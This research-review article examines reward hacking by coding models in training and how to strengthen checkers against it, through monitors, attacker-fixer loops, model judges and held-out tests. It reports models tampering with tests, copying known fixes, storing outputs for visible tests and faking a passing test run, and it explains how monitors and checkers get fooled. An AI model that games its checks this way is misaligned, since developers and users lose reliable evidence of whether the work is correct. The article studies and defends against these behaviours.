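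Højmark and colleagues come closer to a causal test with two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward. Both models had learned to tamper with the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The fictional documents never mentioned tampering, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to tamper with tests. But the comparison doesn't include copies of the models trained on tests that resisted tampering, so it can't separate the effect of the weak tests from that of reinforcement learning in general.

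Anthropic found more deception and sabotage in models that had learned to reward hack, so such training can have serious wider effects. But outsiders can't see how released models were trained. In Cursor's rerun, Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 points and Opus 4.6 lost less than one, and those scores alone can't establish whether the difference came from a leaky training environment or better web search.

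## Experiments that strengthen the checker used in training

A company that trains its own models can change the checker, train again and compare the results. Alibaba's Qwen team did this for several kinds of coding work in *The Verification Horizon*, using three criteria for a good checker. A scalable checker uses few enough resources to run on every answer in a training run. A faithful one measures what the user wanted, not a narrow substitute. A robust one stays faithful on unusual or adversarial answers, including those from a model trained against it.

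The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training. If so, developers would have to keep rebuilding the checker as that model improves.

The claim that fixed rewards stop working as models improve depends on evidence from training, because Rice's theorem, one theoretical argument for it, does not establish it. The theorem rules out only a checker that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. A checker can still avoid false positives by rejecting whatever it can't confirm, as proof checkers do. The theorem also applies equally to weak and strong generators, so it doesn't show that a checker gets worse as the generator improves.

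### A monitor for shortcuts

For bug-fixing tasks, the team first blocked the shortcuts it knew about. It deleted later changes, which may include the fix, from each project's history and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then sorted the attempts of one model, Qwen-Turbo, by behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
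| Tampering with the test software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Retrieving the solution looks like the greatest danger because it has the highest pass rate. Tampering seems to pass less often than honest work, but this comparison could be misleading if the model tampers mostly on tasks it can't solve. In that case, tampering may still be its best chance of passing them.

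During the next training run, the team recorded each attempt's commands, network connections and edits, and compared them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. Any match reduced the reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of recent attempts, and the team added any new recurring shortcuts to the list.

These are the results with and without the monitor, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row adds the two rows above it.

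| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed, flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Without the monitor, the share of unflagged passes dropped sharply late in training, even though the overall pass rate could stay high. The monitored run had no such drop.

### What supports the monitor's figures

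The monitor that set the penalties also counted the shortcuts, so the 0.56% could mean either that the model gave up shortcuts or that it switched to ones that aren't on the list. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it suppresses cheating during training, so even a careful check beforehand wouldn't show which had happened. Penalising a model for what its written reasoning reveals may also teach it to hide its reasoning without changing its behaviour.

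The overall pass rate, which doesn't depend on the monitor, fell by 7.7 points from 68.8%. A drop would be expected if the model stopped using shortcuts on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve. If it had replaced every shortcut with an undetected one, the pass rate would probably have stayed about the same. The drop is therefore evidence that the model used fewer shortcuts, though it can't show how many remain.

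The rise in unflagged passes from 40.22% to 60.53% is weaker evidence that the monitor made the model better at programming. These figures count every flagged pass as a failure, but the unmonitored model may have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. If it could have solved 71% of those tasks, its honest pass rate would also have been about 60.5%, and the entire gain would come from the model cheating less on tasks it could already solve. That is quite possible, since Cursor's rerun suggested that Opus 4.8 Max could solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had retrieved the fix.

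A change of habits still helps someone who relies on the tests. The share of passes in which the monitor detected no shortcuts rose from 58% to 99%. Rerunning both models without access to the answers, as Cursor did, would separate ability from habit without relying on the monitor.

### Judges that run the work

A page can load without errors and still have a broken menu, so the team used model graders for web pages. Its simpler judges worked from source code and fixed screenshots. A more elaborate one operated the page:

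1. A planning model reads the task and the page's structure, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks and form entries.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores the recording against a checklist, with the source code also in view.

Planning all the actions at once costs less than having an agent choose each one after seeing the result of the last.

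When the simpler judges provided the reward, the generator wrote longer and longer code, apparently because it had learned that verbose styling and scripts raised its score. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on held-out tasks were higher. Length is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge's score, but longer code isn't necessarily worse.

People's ratings provide better evidence that the interactive judge is useful. The team had the judge pick the best of four answers to each task and fine-tuned a model on the picks, which raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. But this compares the model with itself before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that a simpler judge would have done worse.

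The simpler judges had looked good by a common standard. Given a rubric, they ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when comparing two pages, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual answers, so a judge that ranks models well can still provide a poor reward.

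The team also built an agent to judge entire software projects. The first version often read the code without running it. Later versions sometimes fixed the generator's bugs before scoring its work, or explained away failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed rules lowered this to 59.6%.

To test whether this judge improved training, the team fine-tuned one model on 9,139 projects that the judge had approved and another on the same number picked at random. Without internet access, the first model scored 23.5 on a separate benchmark and the second scored 21.6. This comparison doesn't rely on the judge's scores, but the benefit was small. A model trained on all 19,050 projects, without using the judge, scored 24.8.

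### Training on repaired tests

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to Zhang's on test suites, training copies of a model on the same tasks with weaker and stronger tests. They began with 17,861 bug-fixing tasks and had an AI agent write plausible but wrong patches and run the tests on them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), at least one wrong patch got full reward.

They then had the tests on these tasks strengthened. The reference solution still had to pass, and every new check had to follow from the bug report or the software's established behaviour, not from how the reference solution happened to work. This succeeded for 4,909 tasks, and the experiment used 4,889 of them. The generator was Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

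| | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks on which all eight attempts in a group passed, by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | At most 55.5% through step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |

In the *Arctic-SWE* comparison, the copy that seemed to be learning less did better on new tasks. Zhang's weakly tested models also looked better in training, but Zhang found almost no difference on new tasks. One possible reason the results differ is that every test suite in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had accepted a wrong patch, whereas Zhang's false positives came mostly from a minority of tasks. The *Arctic-SWE* comparison also used longer tasks and a larger model.

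The newer result, from Liu and colleagues, is less certain than Zhang's because they ran most of their comparisons only once and SWE-bench Verified has weak tests of its own. The copy trained with stronger tests scored higher at every step where they compared the two copies, but measurements from the same run tend to rise and fall together, so they aren't independent confirmations.

### Attackers and fixers

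Strengthening tests requires someone to find the gaps. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing them, and found that 323 (16%) were hackable. They then automated the repair on a smaller set of tasks, using three AI agents in a loop:

1. An attacker tries to pass without doing the task.
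2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the checker to reject that attack.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes.

The loop repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, it cut the success rate of a stronger outside attacker from 39.2% to 16.7%. But the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This check rejected honest solutions that included regularization, a common way to keep such models from fitting noise.

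In an experiment on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save money. The attack success rate fell from 76% to zero, but the final checker also rejected every honest solution. The reference didn't use the standard method of loading custom code, so it kept passing after the fixers had blocked that method. A model then relaxed two of the defences, which raised the pass rate for honest solutions to 98% while the attack success rate stayed at zero.

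Some checkers cannot be fixed. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but deleting the file without overwriting it leaves the same visible result.

In a follow-up paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first isolated the checker by copying only the expected output files into a fresh environment for grading, so an agent could no longer replace the testing software. They also let the loop's attacker read the checker's code, to compensate for its being a weaker model. Each repair had to pass a review, and the repaired checker had to accept a collection of known correct solutions and let a new solver succeed. The next table gives the results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the outside attacker.

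| | Original | After isolation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, checker hidden | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeed, checker visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

When Zeng and colleagues left out the three safeguards, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. With the safeguards and a hidden checker, an honest attempt was 7.5 times as likely to pass as an attack, up from 1.3 times. With a visible checker, it was still only 1.4 times as likely. These ratios compare honest work with deliberate cheating, so they don't measure how strong a pass is as evidence of correctness in ordinary use.

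A model in training usually can't read the checker, so 12.1% is the more relevant figure. But Opus 5 still broke 18 of the 102 repaired tasks within three attempts each, and a training run makes far more attempts. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested how their repairs affect training.

### Repair by engineers and by models

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the SWE-bench Pro benchmark repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and retired another 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final AI audits had flagged. Whenever an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve it from the new text alone.

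Most of the repairs made it easier for correct work to pass. In one task, the instructions led models to report an application as "Sample.app", while the tests expected "Sample". The developers fixed 119 tasks with unstated requirements like this one and 228 with faults in the grading software or environment. They also began grading every patch in a clean copy of the environment. Before this change, an agent could pass without editing any source code by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

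Weak tests got much less attention. The engineers didn't write new tests, so the developers repaired only one task whose tests checked too little and retired 33 others. This may be why Rajan's attacker could still get wrong patches to pass on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Rajan had a model write the missing tests for 11 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The reference solution failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on it. Some of those 65 imported code from the wrong place, which would only make the task useless for training. One required the opposite of the documented behaviour, which could lead training to reward the wrong behaviour.

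A test can also accept the reference but fail to block the wrong patch. In the run without a check against the reference, a model grader marked seven of the eight really hackable tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran the new tests, only one of the eight repairs worked. A later version of the process, which ran each test on both the reference and the wrong patch, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B. Models can evidently write useful tests, but someone has to run them to find out which ones work. A test that blocks one wrong patch may still let others through.

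| Change to the checker | Cost | Wrong work still accepted | Correct work newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor (*The Verification Horizon*) | AI review throughout training | Shortcuts in 0.56% of attempts, by its own count | Unknown, since nobody separated out false alarms |
| Attack and repair (Zhong and colleagues, Terminal-Bench) | Up to 10 rounds per task | 16.7% of attacks | Honest passes fell by 10.9 points |
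| Isolation, then attack and repair (Zeng and colleagues) | Up to 15 rounds per task | 12.1% of attacks, or 63.1% with the checker visible | Honest passes fell by 1.9 points |
| Repair by engineers (Dan and colleagues) | 404 hours | Wrong patches on 23 of 100 sampled tasks | Probably little, as models can solve every remaining task |
| Model-written tests, unchecked (Rajan) | $5.57 for 11 tasks | Wrong patches on 7 of 8 tasks | About 62% of new tests reject the reference |

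The tasks and attackers differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The safeguards seem to matter more than whether people or models make the repairs. Engineers are also too slow for large training sets. At two hours per suite, one engineer would need more than five years of full-time work to repair the 5,351 weak suites that Liu and colleagues found.

### Combining graders

Requiring several graders to agree can also reduce false positives. Suppose each of two graders accepts 98% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, like the checker in the first example. If their mistakes are unrelated, 96% of correct answers but only 1% of wrong ones pass both, and the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 9.8 to 96. If they always make the same mistakes, the ratio stays at 9.8.

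Real graders fall somewhere in between. In Zhou's experiment, other judge models accepted many of the errors that the judge used in training had accepted. Asking the same model several times helps even less with mistakes that it makes consistently. In Rajan's repair experiment, a judge that voted three times was right in 8 of the 15 cases where running the tests could settle whether a test blocked a wrong patch, while a judge asked once was right in 9 of 11 such cases. These numbers are too small to show that voting does harm, but voting required three judgments instead of one.

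The Qwen team had a model vote several times on whether a task's tests matched its instructions. Going from three votes to five raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, from 75.0 to 78.4. Keeping three votes but giving the model worked examples and the reference solution helped more, raising the score to 81.2.

The rule for combining reviewers' opinions also affects which patches are accepted. In Rajan's audit of 873 passing patches, two AI reviewers agreed that 56 were wrong, and only one of them objected to another 36. A developer who accepts only patches that both reviewers approve would reject all 92, including any correct ones among the 36 in dispute. Accepting a patch when either reviewer approves it would let those 36 through.

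Graders that examine different things are less likely to share mistakes. A monitor may detect that a patch was copied from the internet even if it passes every test, and a better test may catch an unintentional bug that wouldn't trigger the monitor. The Qwen team used both kinds of check and also filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. In a separate run, this filter improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and made little difference on the third.

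### Updating the checker during training

The Qwen team kept updating its monitor's list, but its experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor. To show that the updates mattered, the team would also need a run that kept the original list.

Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison with attackers instead of a generator in training. In one version, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then repaired the checker once. Opus 5 then had a success rate of 24.5% when the checker was hidden, compared with 12.1% after repeated rounds of attack and repair.

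One task shows why the repeated rounds helped. The attacker disabled a library function that the tests used to compare results, so the fixer wrote a separate comparison function. The attacker then found a way to overwrite that function, and the fixer moved the comparison into the tests. The single repair had left the library function in place. Opus 5 broke that version in all three attempts, but failed in all three against the version from repeated rounds.

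*Code-A1* (2026) describes a method that trains two competing models, one to write programs and the other to write tests for them. The program writer gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the test writer gets a higher reward when they fail, so the tests should get harder as the programs improve. The test writer could also raise its reward by writing tests that no program can pass, so the reward includes a check that each test is valid.

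*EvolveCoder* (2026) describes a way to strengthen tests over several rounds by showing a test writer a range of candidate programs and their results. To remove unreliable tests, the method discards any that fewer than 10% of the programs pass. This probably catches many faulty tests, but it could also remove good ones that expose a common mistake. For example, if fewer than 10% of the candidate programs for the second-largest task handled duplicates correctly, the filter would discard [5, 5, 3], the test that the original suite lacked.

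## Checks kept out of training

A developer can leave the reward as it is and judge the finished work by a held-out check, a checker that never influences training or the choice of outputs. In the earlier example, after training on three tests, 873 of 1,000 programs passed, and 693 of those were correct. Suppose the developer runs a second, held-out suite on those 873, and it passes 95% of the correct programs and 8% of the wrong ones.

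| | First suite only | Second suite passes 8% of the wrong programs | Second suite passes half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs left | 693 | 658 | 658 |
| Wrong programs left | 180 | 14 | 90 |
| Precision | 79.4% | 97.9% | 88.0% |

The last column shows what happens if the second suite shares some of the first suite's blind spots. A developer who tested the second suite only before training might not see the difference. At that point, 60 of the 600 wrong programs passed the first suite. If the second suite accepted 30 of those 60 and 18 of the other 540, its false-positive rate would also be 8%. But training then triples the number of wrong programs that pass the first suite, and the second suite accepts half of them. The developer therefore needs to measure the second suite on wrong programs that pass the first.

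It matters more that a held-out check's errors are independent of the training checker's than that the check is secret. If all 180 wrong programs are the sorting program, a secret test suite with no duplicates in its lists passes every one, while a published suite that includes [5, 5, 3] catches them all, as long as the model can't tailor its programs to it. Secrecy helps when the model could look up the tests or the answers, as it could on the benchmarks with leaked fixes.

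A forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives an analogy for why a check should stay out of training. Someone looking for a French speaker asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob instead puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who asks for it in French. The next passer-by gets ChatGPT to translate the request, so Bob doesn't learn whether that person speaks French.

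The post discusses tests for misaligned models (those with goals their developers didn't intend) and acknowledges that a weak test achieves little even if nobody trains on it. If 1% of candidate models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Holding a good check back also has a drawback, because the model can't learn from it. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some checks are more useful in training and others are more useful held back. In the *Arctic-SWE* experiment, for example, stronger tests seemed to produce a better model when used as the reward, but they were then no longer an independent measure of that model.

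### Hidden tests that combine features

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, wrote hidden tests of a different kind from the visible ones. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine several. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test might need all three in one query. The instructions already require these combinations, and a reference program passes both suites. The researchers measure:

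gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

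Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). The gap is also an uncertain measure of reward hacking, although Zhao and colleagues use it as one. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The program would pass 95% of single-feature tests but only 81% of hidden tests that need four features, a 14-point gap without any gaming. Weaker models had larger gaps, which inability explains at least as well as gaming does.

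When Zhao and colleagues read some of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the program, because the visible score is too high either way. It matters more for the claim that optimisation weakens a test, which one run clearly supports. In that run, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of stored outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, but the search program kept it because it ranked candidates by visible score.

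In SpecBench, agents revised their programs and a search program chose among the results, but no model's parameters changed. SpecBench therefore can't show what training on the visible tests would do. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The share of tasks that showed a gain on the visible speed test but no gain in a realistic workload rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

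Showing the agents some combined tests had mixed results. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the task had only 11 hidden tests, so each was worth about 9 points. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

A separate case study shows how a large test suite can miss a whole kind of error. A C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote under human supervision passes a well-known suite of more than 900 programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the extra failures on the hidden tests were invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one with a `break` statement outside a loop. The well-known suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so hiding a random part of it during development wouldn't have exposed the problem.

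### Holding back part of the same suite

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) took 154 hard problems from programming contests and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of 10. Coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could read and edit the remaining tests.

Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Ten used some kind of shortcut, but the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other programs, written by Anthropic's agent, relied on a rule of thumb and passed every test, visible and hidden. One program of this type computed the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones. If 0 is usually right in the visible tests, it will usually be right in a random sample of hidden ones too. A program that is wrong on 3% of random tests has a 74% chance of passing ten.

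A model judge that read the code did better. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed none of the known shortcuts, and the hidden tests added little to its results. The sample was small, with 12 confirmed cases in the comparison of judges. People reviewed mainly the programs that some automatic method had flagged, so shortcuts that every method missed would not appear in the count. Gabor and colleagues warn that cheating is probably easier for judges to spot in contest problems than in large projects.

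The judge was itself a held-out check, since nobody had trained the agents to satisfy it. Wang's experiment, in which some judges were partly fooled within about 20 training steps, suggests that this judge might have become less accurate if it had been used as a reward. Hidden tests are still useful as a cheap first filter. On the clear problems, they rejected every wrong program that relied on stored answers or altered tests.

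### Tests written after seeing the work

People who write a hidden test suite have to guess which mistakes a generator will make. In the TESTJACK audit, an AI agent instead read each passing program and wrote tests for the faults it suspected. Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) this way. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate over all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

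Without DeepSWE, where the count depends heavily on how strictly one reads the instructions, the audit rejected 18.6% of passing attempts.

Yao and colleagues also tested cheaper methods on three of the benchmarks. SWE-ABS, which adds tests to each task without using any of the submitted attempts, caught only 9.9% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected. Another method audits up to three attempts per task and runs any new tests on the remaining attempts. It caught 72.4%, at about 15% of the full audit's cost. Most of the faults therefore seem to depend on how a particular program works, which makes them hard to predict from the task alone.

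Both cheaper methods also rejected many attempts that the full audit had accepted. These made up about half of their rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute much of the second method's disagreement with the audit to unclear instructions, which leave it debatable whether the behavior the new test checks for is required.

Even the full audit misses some errors. Because the reference solution must pass every new test, the audit can't detect a missing feature that the reference also lacks. If the instructions only imply a requirement and most of the models skip it, the audit attributes the omission to the instructions and doesn't count it as an error. This avoids penalising models for missing requirements they couldn't have known about. But Yao and colleagues point out that models may also skip a requirement they do recognise, because rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour the tests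 don't cover. If training taught most models to skip the same implied requirement, the audit wouldn't count that as an error either.

### How often people can reuse hidden data

A hidden check stops being fully independent once someone sees its results and acts on them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and hid half of them. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was over 63% accurate on the hidden half, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new examples. Each attribute had matched the hidden labels slightly by chance, and the classifier combined these small matches.

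Dwork and colleagues then designed a way to reuse hidden data safely:

1. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The procedure computes it on the training data and on the hidden data.
3. If the two values are close, the analyst receives only the training value. Otherwise, the analyst receives the hidden value with some random noise added.

The procedure also adds noise to the comparison. The analyst learns very little about the hidden data unless a result has overfitted, meaning it fits the training data much better than new data. The number of questions the procedure can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden examples, n, as long as the analyst overfits no more than roughly n² times. In the random-data experiment, the procedure prevented the false result, but its reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points.

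The guarantee only keeps the reported score close to the score on further tests of the same kind, so it protects against a lucky choice of hidden examples but not against blind spots in the tests. If tests of that kind never include duplicates, the sorting program can mishandle duplicates and still score 100%.

In theory, reusing a test set without safeguards could quickly make its scores unreliable. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares two cases for k models and n test examples. If researchers choose all the models without looking at the results, the largest error in the scores is around √(log k ÷ n). If they use earlier results to build later models, a simple strategy can raise it to around √(k ÷ n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, these errors are about 2.6 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constants.

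Studies of real benchmarks found much less damage. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. These drops could be mistaken for the result of years of tuning to the old tests.

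But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the best ones usually lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the top model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newer and better models should have lost more, because their developers had more time to tune them. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder.

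*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, but see their scores on the other part only at the end. The two scores usually agreed closely, even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. Where there were signs of overfitting, the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a split that wasn't random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a reasonable minimum of 10,000 test examples, far more than the 11 to 299 hidden tests for each SpecBench task.

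### Why a reward puts more pressure on a check

The image benchmarks lasted so long partly because they leave little to exploit. A classifier has to name what is in a picture, and a wrong name scores a point only if the label is wrong too. Researchers could overfit only to the particular images in the test set. A test suite for programs, however, can accept an endless number of wrong programs, and an agent may be able to change the tests.

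Reinforcement learning also gives more detailed feedback than a Kaggle competition. A Kaggle competitor receives one score for thousands of predictions and usually has to think of a change that might raise it. In reinforcement learning, the checker scores each answer separately, and the algorithm immediately makes the passing answers more likely. A run that samples eight answers to each of 1,000 tasks produces more than 35,247 answers by the end of its fifth pass over the tasks.

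Researchers also tend to build similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62%. Testing a new model of a familiar type therefore gives researchers little new information about the test set.

Human competitors can overfit when they automate the search for better settings. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It ranked first on the public scores but finished eighth on the private scores.

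### How a hidden check leaks back into development

When AI developers train several versions of a model and release the one with the best score on a hidden check, that score tends to overstate the model's ability. Suppose 20 versions would each solve 70% of tasks in the long run, and the hidden check has 200 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average, 6 points above its true rate. With 10,000 tasks, the excess would be less than one point. Real versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so their scores vary together and the excess should be smaller.

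A larger hidden check reduces this luck but doesn't remove the blind spots. If one of the 20 versions writes the sorting program more often and the hidden tests also lack duplicates, the developer may choose that version because of its mistake. This choice still applies much weaker pressure than a reward, since the developer chooses only once among the 20 versions and the hidden check never affects individual answers during training.

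More information from the hidden tests leaks into training if developers study the failures and add similar tasks to the next run. The model may well improve, but the hidden suite then has fewer errors left to detect. If the developers fixed every fault it revealed, any remaining wrong programs would pass both the training suite and the hidden one. The likelihood ratio of a hidden-suite pass would then fall to about 1, even if no hidden test had ever supplied a reward.
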